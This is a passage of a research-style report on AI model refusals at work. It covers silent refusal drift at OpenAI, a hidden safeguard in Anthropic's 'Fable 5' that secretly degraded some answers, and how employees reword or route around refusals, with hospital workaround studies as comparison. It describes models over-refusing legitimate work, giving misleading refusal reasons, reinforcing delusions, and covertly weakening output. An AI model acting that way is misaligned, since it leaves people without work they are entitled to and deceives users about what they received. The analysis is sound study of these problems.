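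Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, but refusals on some topics rose without any announcement from OpenAI. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while those of GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter did not rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals of pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later.

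These percentages are based on very few pages. The rise to 20 percent came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the topic of Israel's global image had at most about ten. AI Watchman also sent each page only once per round. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the pages in some rounds and refused them in others, so some of the change in the percentages could be random.

To test this, the team sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. The repeated tests are good evidence that refusals were high in September but weaker evidence of a rise, because nobody had run the same 100 trials in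 August. The team reported no repeated tests for the pages on Israel.

The team also could not find out why the refusals had changed. They noted that Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but acknowledged that they could only speculate about a connection. The models' explanations were little help. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, yet in more than 380 cases the model repeated a page longer than one it had refused as too long. An employee who gets such an explanation might shorten the request and never suspect a change in policy.

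Newer models have since followed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so these results describe OpenAI's models in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues later found a larger shift of a different kind when they compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with the August results of SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by one of their co-authors. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts and the same alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing explains the reversal. However, the sample is small, and the word "latest" in the alias indicates that the model may change. Because the change was for the better, a company watching only for complaints would probably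 have missed it.

Kaplan reviewed the studies of behavioral change in deployed models, including one by Kirgis and colleagues, and found that none reported the smallest change it could detect. These studies can show that large shifts happen, but they don't establish how often a model drifts by a few percentage points, which might be enough to affect one team at an insurer.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

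In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers without telling the user.

The safeguard applied to requests about building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5's other new safeguards switched the user to a weaker model and displayed a notice, but this one left Fable 5 in place and made it less effective. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which listed the possible methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient" fine-tuning. This means Anthropic could alter the request, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or adjust a small number of its weights.

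Anthropic had disclosed all this, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release on June 9. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it appalling.

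The safeguard may not have been a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, because it was part of a named release and the system card described it. But that hardly mattered to users, because a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability, had misunderstood the question or was working under a restriction. Without a refusal, the researcher also had no cue to reword the request, and there was nothing to report or count.

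Anthropic reversed course the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and a wish to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI.

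The system card's changelog records the replacement under June 11. The revised card no longer describes the original methods in detail, but a passage on the first version refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and mentions that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. A company that reads only the current card can learn that a hidden safeguard existed, but little about how it worked.

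The closest parallel at another provider is OpenAI's router, which moves particularly sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models that reason for longer. OpenAI has disclosed that the router exists, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test it at scale because the API doesn't reproduce it. Abraham and Bucknall similarly left routing out of their scorecard because none of the nine providers reported in its API responses how it had routed a request. Fable 5's fallback labels are a partial exception.

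### Why providers keep some changes quiet

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's unusually direct explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying variations until one gets through, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard doesn't give them that feedback, so it can target a narrower set of requests and stop fewer harmless ones, and the company can release the model sooner.

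When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The hidden safeguard had probably spared some legitimate researchers a refusal, but it left everyone else in the field unsure whether their answers were genuine.

Other reasons for not telling users have less to do with attackers. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure rules because the rules would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce the flexibility that silent updates allow. A provider might also reasonably worry that if it sent a notice for every edit to a system prompt, users would miss the few that matter.

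The argument about attackers is a better reason to hide how a safeguard works than to hide that it has changed. A determined attacker tests a model constantly and will probably notice a new filter before an insurer's compliance department does. An announcement could still help less attentive attackers by telling them when to try again. But providers can describe a change without publishing a way around it, as Anthropic did in August for its biology classifier.

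Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the disclosure to the change. A provider that altered a system prompt, classifier or routing rule would have to log the change publicly within a fixed period. If a model's answers to a large set of test prompts drifted past a threshold, the provider would update its documentation. A significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts would require a full new evaluation. The researchers offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a provider could keep its results steady on the test prompts while the model's behavior changed on other prompts. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

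## What do employees do when an AI tool refuses?

When an AI assistant refuses an investigator's question, the investigator can reword it, try another tool, do the work by hand or tell someone. Researchers know a good deal about how refusals make people feel, but much less about which of these options people choose. Most of the direct evidence comes from outside the workplace, and workplace surveys focus on unapproved AI tools.

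### How people feel about a refusal

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of refusing requests. They ran two studies, one on requests a model was unable to fulfill and one on requests its policies restricted. Participants found brief denials with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally liked replies that steered them toward something else.

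Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the user's purpose also matters. Each of their 480 US participants put two requests to each of four chatbots, with a motive supplied for every request, and rated the replies. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most, but the way the model declined also affected ratings. Flat refusals were rated worst, including on whether people would use the chatbot again. People minded partial compliance least of the refusals. This kind of reply gives general information but leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and it lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal.

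This preference is a problem for an organization that wants to track refusals, because partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and leaves out any statement that the model is declining. As with Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, staff might not notice anything to report.

So far, models seldom respond with partial compliance. The nine models Zheng and colleagues tested used it less than any other form of refusal. Li and colleagues, who defined the term a little differently, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, some much newer, and only 4 percent of the responses were partially compliant. If providers start training models to give the replies users prefer, refusals will annoy users less and will be harder to count.

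Explanations make refusals easier to accept when refusals are few, but may help less when there are more. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, each participant saw replies to 18 questions, and the system refused none, two or four of them. With two refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Two in 18 is about 11 percent, close to the rate at which models refused the student defenders in the Scale AI study. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The insurer's investigators went from few refusals to many, so a better explanation might not have helped them much.

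Surprisingly, the refusals had no measurable effect on how participants rated the system overall, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. If that holds at work, an annual satisfaction survey could miss a rise in refusals that irritates staff every day. But participants typically spent about 17 minutes on the study, and nothing they cared about depended on the answers. An investigator who has put up with refusals for months may well judge the tool more harshly.

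Participants in these last two experiments only rated prepared replies and couldn't ask again. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users rephrase a request, change their behavior or come to distrust the model. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### What people do next

Some people change tools after a refusal. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, along with 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. Six users gave follow-up interviews. One described switching from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as the participant wanted but "could guide me somehow". Another was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help.

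A third user became warier of the chatbot after he mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He began to wonder how the company would use what he told the chatbot. An employee who reacted the same way would have a reason to leave out context next time.

These accounts show that such reactions happen, but not how often. The participants volunteered, and several of them saw the chatbot as a friend or companion, which probably made a refusal more painful than it would be for someone checking a claim. They also had no employer with rules about which chatbot to use.

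Chat logs are better evidence of behavior because they don't depend on what people remember or choose to admit. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. In about 7 percent of the classified turns, ChatGPT stated a limitation, such as being unable to browse the web.

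Some students reworded their requests. One asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why "you" were qualified, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, then asked for a sample answer and got one. Others gave up. When ChatGPT couldn't compare two coloring book pages because it couldn't see images, one student wrote "dumbass" and ended the conversation.

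The statistical results seem to conflict. When students met more of these stated limitations, they used ChatGPT less the following week but took longer to abandon it altogether. Ammari and colleagues explain this from the transcripts, where students who reworded their requests stayed and the others left. A simpler explanation may be that committed users get more of every kind of response, including refusals. The estimated 97 percent lower risk of abandonment is also too large to take literally from a sample of 36 people.

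The study differs greatly from the insurer's case in other ways too. Most of the refusals were for things ChatGPT couldn't do, and the students could use any tool they liked. Even the successful rewording looks more like a clarification than a workaround, because the second question described what the student wanted more accurately than the first.

A larger set of logs contains many refusals but no account of what followed them. *WildChat* is a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one explicit refusal in 138 of 450 programming conversations drawn from it, or 31 percent. The researchers' labeling rules favored conversations in which the model hadn't simply supplied a program, so this is not a normal refusal rate. Some refusals gave a misleading reason. In one, the model told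 a user that collecting data from websites was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The actual obstacle was that the model had no internet access, which rewording the request could not fix.

No known study has counted how often users send a similar request shortly after a refusal and get an answer. Researchers could count these cases in collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat, but they would miss anyone who took the question to a different tool.

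The provider often recommends rewording. On its help page, Anthropic tells users that they can edit a blocked message and retry, and that editing "often helps" when they switch back to Fable after a fallback. An employee who follows this advice has nothing to hide, but she also has no reason to think that anyone in compliance would want to know about it.

### Surveys of hidden AI use

Workplace surveys measure whether employees use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved and whether they admit it, rather than how they respond to refusals. The largest is a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis summarize along with a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports one by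 the computer maker Lenovo. Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, ran a survey in spring 2026.

| Survey | People surveyed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 | 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work |
| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 | 44% had used AI against their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use |
| Cybernews, 2025 | Over 1,000 US employees | 59% used unapproved AI tools |
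| Lenovo, 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organizations | Between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside the IT department's control |
| Atlassian, 2026 | 1,006 US knowledge workers | Nearly 80% were open about their AI use with managers and peers |

The results differ so much partly because the surveys asked different questions. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 78 percent is a share of people who already used AI, while Cybernews's 59 percent is a share of all the employees it surveyed. The global study's 44 percent covers any use that breaks company policy, which could include pasting confidential data into an approved assistant. The sponsors also have their own interests. Lenovo, for example, sells equipment and services to IT departments, and it found that those departments had too little control.

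The findings differ most on secrecy. In the global study, most people had avoided revealing their AI use, whereas most of Atlassian's respondents said they were open about it. Both findings can be true, because someone who talks freely about AI with her manager may still have kept quiet about using it for one important report. Atlassian's survey also came a year later and covered only the US, and attitudes may have relaxed as AI became more common. Its result is a reason not to assume that employees routinely hide their AI use.

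All of these surveys measure unapproved tool use or concealment, and none measures what employees do after a refusal. An investigator at the insurer who rewords five refused questions a day in the approved assistant, and tells her manager, would not be counted in any row of the table. A colleague who plans a team lunch with his personal chatbot account would count as a shadow AI user, even though the approved assistant has never refused him anything.

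Refusals probably explain only part of shadow AI. Just 33 percent of employees in the Cybernews survey said that the approved tools fully met their needs, but a tool can also fall short by being slow, out of date or hard to reach. The timing also counts against refusals as the main cause. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The leaders consistently said that staff had used public AI tools before the organization approved any and carried on afterwards, so this use began when there was no approved assistant to refuse them.

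An employee who already uses a personal chatbot could find refusals easier to work around. She doesn't have to find a new tool when the approved one refuses, and she may already know which questions the personal one will answer. In the global study, 70 percent of people who used AI at work used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer provided, so some must have used both.

### Why people keep quiet

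Telling colleagues about AI use can damage a person's reputation. Between March 30 and April 7, 2026, Atlassian asked 961 US knowledge workers to judge an email in which an imaginary colleague summarized a business proposal. Everyone read the same email with a note, but only some of the notes said the colleague had used AI. Participants who were told about the AI use were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project.

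Atlassian also reports that participants rated the AI user as "10x lazier". A ratio like that can be large just because hardly anyone called the other colleague lazy, so the 24-point drop is more informative. Participants were more likely to recommend the colleague when the note said AI helped the team and the client (51 percent) than when it said AI saved time (43 percent), but they were most likely to when the note didn't mention AI.

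The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among participants whose own workplaces celebrated AI use. Atlassian concludes that this is an effect of workplace culture. It may be, but the company didn't assign people to workplaces at random, and AI enthusiasts may be more likely to work in such places. A single note about AI might also matter less to real colleagues, who know each other's work, than it did to strangers judging one email.

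An investigator who tells compliance that the assistant declined her question also reveals that she was using AI for the case and what she wanted from it. The refusal may also contain a reprimand, which would make it harder to forward than an error code. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested justified their refusals mainly by saying that the request was harmful or wrong. The prompts in that study were harmful, so the justification often fitted, but a model that mistakes a fraud investigation for fraud might respond in the same way. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed said she felt shame the first time an AI tool refused her request.

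People seem most reluctant to disclose their AI use when the work is important. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. If investigators feel the same way, compliance would hear about refusals on routine letters sooner than refusals on a major fraud case.

Employees also work around refusals because they value the time AI saves them. According to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, more than half of the people in a 2026 survey by the IT company TrustedTech said AI saved them at least three hours a week. Someone with a deadline can reword a question in a minute, while reporting a refusal takes longer and won't get the answer any sooner. They might also worry that a report will lead the company to restrict the tool.

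Threats of discipline may produce more secrecy than compliance. Nearly a third of the employees in the TrustedTech survey said they would keep using AI tools even if the rules prohibited them and they risked disciplinary action. Anyone who plans to ignore a ban has a reason not to report what happens when they use the tools. The other employees might obey, although some people who would break a rule won't admit it in a survey. Monitoring can also encourage secrecy. Help Net Security reports that some decision-makers may avoid approved platforms because they don't want their activity tracked or linked to their names. If so, a company that starts recording refusals could push some employees toward tools it doesn't monitor.

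Employees who stay silent aren't always hiding something. About 14 percent of TrustedTech's respondents used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them. In the Cybernews survey, 23 percent said their company had no policy on unapproved AI, 16 percent didn't know whether it had one, and another 16 percent said the company actively encouraged such tools. Only 10 percent said it strictly prohibited them. Few companies have any rule about what to do after a refusal, and employees can't hide that they broke a rule they have never heard of. An investigator may therefore say nothing because nobody has asked.

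### When managers already know

Many managers know that their employees use unapproved AI tools and accept it. Cybernews found that 57 percent of employees who used such tools said their direct managers knew and approved. The Journal of Accountancy's article doesn't make clear whether that means 57 percent of all such users or only of those who had shared sensitive information.

Managers also use unapproved AI more than their staff do. In the TrustedTech survey, 65 percent of decision-makers used it, compared with 31 percent of other employees. Cybernews put the figure at 93 percent for executives and senior managers. Both surveys are open to question, and Help Net Security's article on TrustedTech gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. But both found higher use among managers, and the Australian interviews are consistent with this. Leaders interviewed by Baruwal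 Chhetri and colleagues described unapproved AI use at every level, including among managers and among administrators with special access to computer systems. One leader admitted using it to write a technical report.

Junior staff therefore do not necessarily hide workarounds from their bosses. At the insurer, a team leader may have shown the investigators how to reword their questions, or recommended the personal chatbot he uses himself. This openness spreads the workaround through the team, but compliance may still not know about it. A manager who would have to explain his own unapproved tools also has less reason to report the workaround.

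Senior leaders can know that unapproved AI use is common without knowing much about it. Leaders at all but one of the 27 Australian organizations described it as widespread. One was "100% sure" it was happening, and another estimated that 80 or 90 percent of people did it. The exception was an organization that had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. These impressions may be too high or too low, and because the study focused on senior roles, it could have missed what frontline staff do. An insurance executive with the same impression would have good grounds for a policy on personal accounts, but she still wouldn't know that the approved assistant had started refusing fraud questions, or that some of her investigators had switched tools because of this.

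## What have studies of workarounds and shadow IT found?

Employees worked around computer systems long before they had AI assistants. The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses give out medicines using software designed to catch mistakes. The hospital studies explain why careful people bypass a safeguard and what can go wrong when they do. Their findings apply only partly to AI refusals, which differ from hospital alerts in important ways.

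### Alter's theory of workarounds

Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) uses published examples from many kinds of workplace to build a general account of how workarounds happen. He defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working. The obstacle that prompts it may be a faulty machine, missing information or a rule, and the goal may be the organization's or only the employee's.

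The process starts with the setting, which includes what managers reward and what they monitor. At the insurer, managers reward closed cases and nobody counts refusals. Then something gets in the way of a goal. The assistant refuses to answer a question about staged accidents, say, and an investigator with a case to finish feels she needs another way to get the answer. She considers her options, which depend on what she knows how to do. She weighs each option's benefit against the effort, the chance of getting into trouble and any ethical doubts. Then she either drops the idea or picks an option and carries it out, often improvising.

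The last step is the consequences, which Alter divides into local effects and broader effects on other people's work. In one of his examples, from insurance sales, call center software required operators to enter customer details before it would quote a premium, so they typed in dummy data. This got the caller a quote but left false information in the customer database for anyone who relied on it later. Most important for oversight, Alter also cites studies in which workarounds hid errors and inefficiencies that someone should have corrected.

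If Alter is right about how people choose, rewording the request should be one of the most common responses to an AI refusal. It takes a minute, requires no special knowledge and carries little risk, since Anthropic suggests editing a blocked message. Stricter monitoring of personal accounts would make it riskier for the investigator to use one, which would make rewording more attractive.

The theory has had little testing, however. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers and found several that used Alter's definition but none that used his theory to study workarounds. Alter built the theory from published examples, many of which lacked the detail to confirm every step, and he found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered but never tried. The theory therefore can't predict when an employee will stop and report an obstacle instead of working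 around it. It also assumes a fairly deliberate choice, whereas someone who has reworded a hundred questions probably does it without thinking.

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk also consider the definition too broad. They propose that a workaround is another path to the same goal when the designed path is blocked, and that it leaves the block at least partly in place. This excludes acts for which no approved path exists. Some researchers had called it a workaround when hospital employees looked up the medical records of a congresswoman who had been shot, without a medical reason, but under the narrower definition this was just snooping. The narrower definition still covers an investigator who rewords a question to catch a fraudster, but not an employee who tricks the assistant into helping him stage his own accident.

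### Barcode scanning in hospitals

Mistakes in giving a drug to a patient are especially dangerous because there is no later step where someone might catch them. Many hospitals therefore use barcode scanning, which Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) describe in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. The nurse collects the drugs, checks their labels against the electronic record, and scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The software compares the scans with the doctor's order to confirm the patient, drug, dose, route and time. If something doesn't match, it issues an alert. The nurse can either correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. A central database stores every alert and override.

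Barcode scanning seems to prevent medication errors, though not in every hospital. *Information technology and medication safety* (Van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found significantly more. *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (Lichtner and Dowding) says the system can prevent errors only if nurses finish all the checks before giving the drug, one patient at a time.

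Koppel and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in a formal analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of override records. They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In another, nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff changed or added a step. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply closets or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

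The team identified 31 causes, most of which involved equipment, supplies or the organization of the work. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some computer carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms. Nurses could confuse the beep for a successful scan with the beep for a wrong one. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some drug barcodes and made them unreadable.

Override records from four of the hospitals in December 2005 showed that nurses had overridden the system for 10.3 percent of the medications they recorded. For about three-quarters of these overrides, the only stated reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan, which left it unclear whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Asking staff for a reason can therefore produce thousands of entries that explain little.

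A Dutch team measured how often nurses used workarounds overall and whether medication errors were more common when they did, neither of which Koppel and colleagues had measured. Observers accompanied nurses at four hospitals between 2014 and 2016 and saw 272 nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew someone was watching them but not exactly what the observers were recording. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues' (2020) *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports at least one workaround for 3,633 of these doses, or 62.7 percent. An earlier paper on the same data gave the figure as 66 percent. The most common workaround was not scanning anything.

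That earlier paper, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues' (2018) *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, found that the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (95 percent confidence interval, 2.49 to 3.78). The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, and the figure is adjusted for some other differences between the cases.

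The study doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a ward had six or more patients per nurse as when it had five or fewer, and overworked nurses may also make more errors for other reasons. Under the study protocol (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the analysis would adjust for factors such as the ward, the time of day and the type of drug, but not for the number of patients per nurse. Also, 78 percent of the errors were omissions, in which the patient never got a prescribed drug. Skipping a scan could contribute to an omission, but the connection is less direct than when a nurse gives an unscanned drug to the wrong person.

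The Dutch team found no significant link between workarounds and a nurse's experience, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main problem. If the findings on experience and workload also apply to office work, the insurer may reduce workarounds more by giving investigators fewer cases or more time than by training them further on the approved assistant.

For *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) spent 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and held interviews and focus groups, with 113 participants in all. Most nurses said they wanted to follow policy, but being a good nurse seemed to require workarounds. They saw workarounds as a mark of expertise but also as unsafe for patients and themselves.

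Some of the nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds, though the researchers routinely saw workarounds on the wards. Debono and colleagues point out that nurses who are used to solving problems by themselves may not recognize their solutions as workarounds or think them worth mentioning. A survey of investigators about working around refusals could miss many cases for the same reason, even if everyone answered honestly.

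### Why a good fix can prevent learning

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, management researchers who studied how hospital nurses handle everyday problems, distinguished between first-order and second-order problem solving. In first-order problem solving, a worker finishes the task without doing anything about the cause of the problem. For example, a nurse whose scanner fails might borrow one from the next ward. In second-order problem solving, the worker also does something about the cause, such as telling whoever maintains the scanners. A workaround in Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's sense is a first-order solution because the block remains for the next person.

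Because first-order solutions work, they can prevent an organization from learning. The patient gets the drug on time and the manager sees a ward running smoothly, so nobody has a reason to look into the scanner. The nurse on the next shift then has to solve the same problem again. A poor fix might have caused a delay or a complaint, and the hospital would have heard about the fault sooner.

Professional pride may add to the problem. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, found that nurses' use of workarounds depended partly on group norms, loyalty to colleagues and wanting to appear competent. A nurse who quietly copes may seem more capable than one who keeps reporting broken equipment, although the second nurse is more useful to the hospital.

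The barcode study by Koppel and colleagues includes an example of both kinds of problem solving. After some scanner and cart batteries failed, staff kept them charging continually, which made them fail even sooner. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the manufacturers changed some of their hardware and software in response to the researchers' findings. Both fixes required the information to reach someone who could change the equipment.

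An investigator at the insurer who finds a wording that works and shares it with her team helps her colleagues, but she solves only the first-order problem. To address the cause, she would have to tell compliance or the supplier that the assistant has started refusing fraud questions. Even that may not remove the cause, because the insurer can't retrain the model or adjust the provider's classifiers the way a hospital can replace its batteries. But the insurer could ask the supplier what has changed or choose a second tool for fraud work.

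Employees can still finish a task before someone fixes the underlying problem. A nurse with a patient in pain, for example, should find another scanner first and report the broken one later. But once the patient has the drug, the report no longer seems urgent.

### Risks and benefits of shadow IT

Shadow IT often begins when the approved technology doesn't let people do their jobs. Alter describes a study of an international hotel chain that limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networks. Its sales and marketing staff needed larger attachments and social networks to keep in touch with customers. Employees secretly used mobile devices to connect to the faster networks reserved for guests. One marketing manager paid for a private network connection, with the tacit support of an immediate boss and the hotel's general manager.

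The approved system at the hotels worked as intended, but its rules didn't suit the work. An AI refusal can create a similar situation. The hotel managers tacitly supported the workarounds, much as some managers know about their staff's unapproved AI tools and don't tell the IT department.

The studies that Alter reviews describe several risks of shadow systems, including security problems and private spreadsheets whose data and calculations conflicted with the company's official records. Some add-ons to accounting software bypassed internal controls such as supervisory review. The critics he cites argue that shadow systems spread through an organization and make reliable information impossible.

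Employees still need what a shadow system provided after it is removed. At one firm, many shadow systems disappeared when the company introduced new business software but later reappeared in its business units. The same could happen at a company that blocks personal chatbots if the approved assistant still refuses to answer questions that staff need to ask.

Alter objects to terms like "shadow system" because they imply that the system is illegitimate and discourage people from looking for its benefits. An unofficial system can reveal what the official one lacks or serve as a check on it. Staff at a community college, for example, counted some things by hand because they didn't trust the computer system's figures. Similarly, an investigator who puts the same question to the approved assistant and a personal chatbot may be the first to notice that the approved one has changed. But if she had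 no permission to use the chatbot, she can't easily report the change without revealing how she found out.

A workaround can also lead to an official improvement. Alter describes how someone improvises a solution in minutes, colleagues adopt it over days or weeks, and the organization eventually builds it into its procedures or software. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk cite a study in which workarounds provided useful feedback to people introducing a new system. In another, employees used workarounds to make business software fit their work, but the organization lost some control as a result.

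The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from interviews and observations, which can show that a workaround led to an improvement but not how often this happens. In their 2019 review, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk counted three studies that reported harmful consequences and three that reported beneficial ones, with one study in both groups. Only one of the papers that theorized about workarounds tested its ideas statistically. It found that more workarounds were associated with lower overall benefits from a system, and that dissatisfied users were more likely to use workarounds. Poor systems could account for both results, so the study doesn't show that banning workarounds would help.

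### How far the comparison with AI refusals holds

A skipped scan sometimes leaves an obvious gap in a hospital's records, but nurses' workarounds can also leave records that look normal, as a reworded question to an AI can. The table compares three health care workarounds with similar responses to an AI refusal. The first two come from Koppel and colleagues and the third from a study of nursing homes that Alter cites. The table's descriptions of what the records could show are partly inference.

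| Hospital workaround | What the records could show | Similar response to an AI refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a drug without scanning it | A missing scan, or an override with a reason | Doing the work by hand or in a personal account |
| Scanning a copy of the patient's wristband | An ordinary scan | Wording a question cautiously from the start |
| Entering several smaller doses when the software blocks a large one | Several ordinary orders | Splitting a task into pieces |

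The nursing home case is the closest to an AI refusal, because the software was designed to block excessive doses. The block was supposed to make someone reconsider the order, but staff usually got around it without discussing the dose with the pharmacist or doctor.

A reworded question can also leave more evidence than a copied wristband does, because an insurer that keeps full records will have both the refusal and the answer that followed. That evidence is missing only if the insurer doesn't record refusals or investigators have learned to avoid triggering them.

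A more important difference is that a hospital has a list of prescribed drugs and a written procedure for giving them, so it can count the missing scans. The Dutch observers identified workarounds by comparing what they saw with each ward's procedures. The insurer has no list of the questions its investigators should have asked and no official wording for them, so even someone who read every conversation might not recognize a second question as a workaround.

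Hospital software also gives nurses an approved way to override an alert. They enter a reason and carry on, so the hospital has a record, even if many of the reasons are vague. The insurer's investigators have no override button, but they can get around a refusal by rewording the question, without having to explain why they thought the refusal was wrong.

Refusals may also be wrong more often than scanner alerts, although no known study compares the two. A scanner checks whether a barcode matches an order. It can still reject a correct dose, as when the pharmacy sends two 20-milligram tablets and the system accepts only one 40-milligram tablet, but the nurse can see why by looking at the packages. A refusal depends on a judgment about possible harm that the investigator usually can't inspect, and some providers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. In the Scale AI study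 of student cyber defenders, every refusal affected someone with a legitimate reason to ask. Nearly all the refusals that the insurer's investigators get will probably block legitimate work too.

If so, many refusal workarounds do less harm than skipping a scan, and some do none. But frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. Alter recounts how staff at an AT&T telephone switching station that served New York's airports disabled alarms about battery power after repeated false warnings. When the station later lost power, the missing alarms helped turn a manageable problem into one that disrupted flights for 85,000 passengers. Similarly, an investigator who assumes that every refusal is a mistake could reword her request to get around a justified refusal.

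The two kinds of safeguard also differ in how they change. Koppel and colleagues could list the version numbers of one hospital's scanning software and the months of its upgrades. Anyone who noticed a sudden rise in overrides could therefore have checked whether it followed an upgrade. The insurer may have no such dates for changes to its assistant. Its investigators' workarounds may hide a change that it cannot discover any other way, whereas a hospital can usually find the fault behind a nurse's workaround by inspecting its own equipment.

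## How does a workaround become normal practice?

When an investigator at the insurer rewords a refused question, she solves her immediate problem. A year later the whole fraud department may word its questions her way, and recent hires may not know why. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. She developed the idea from a case in which nearly everyone involved knew about the problem.

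### The Challenger launch decision

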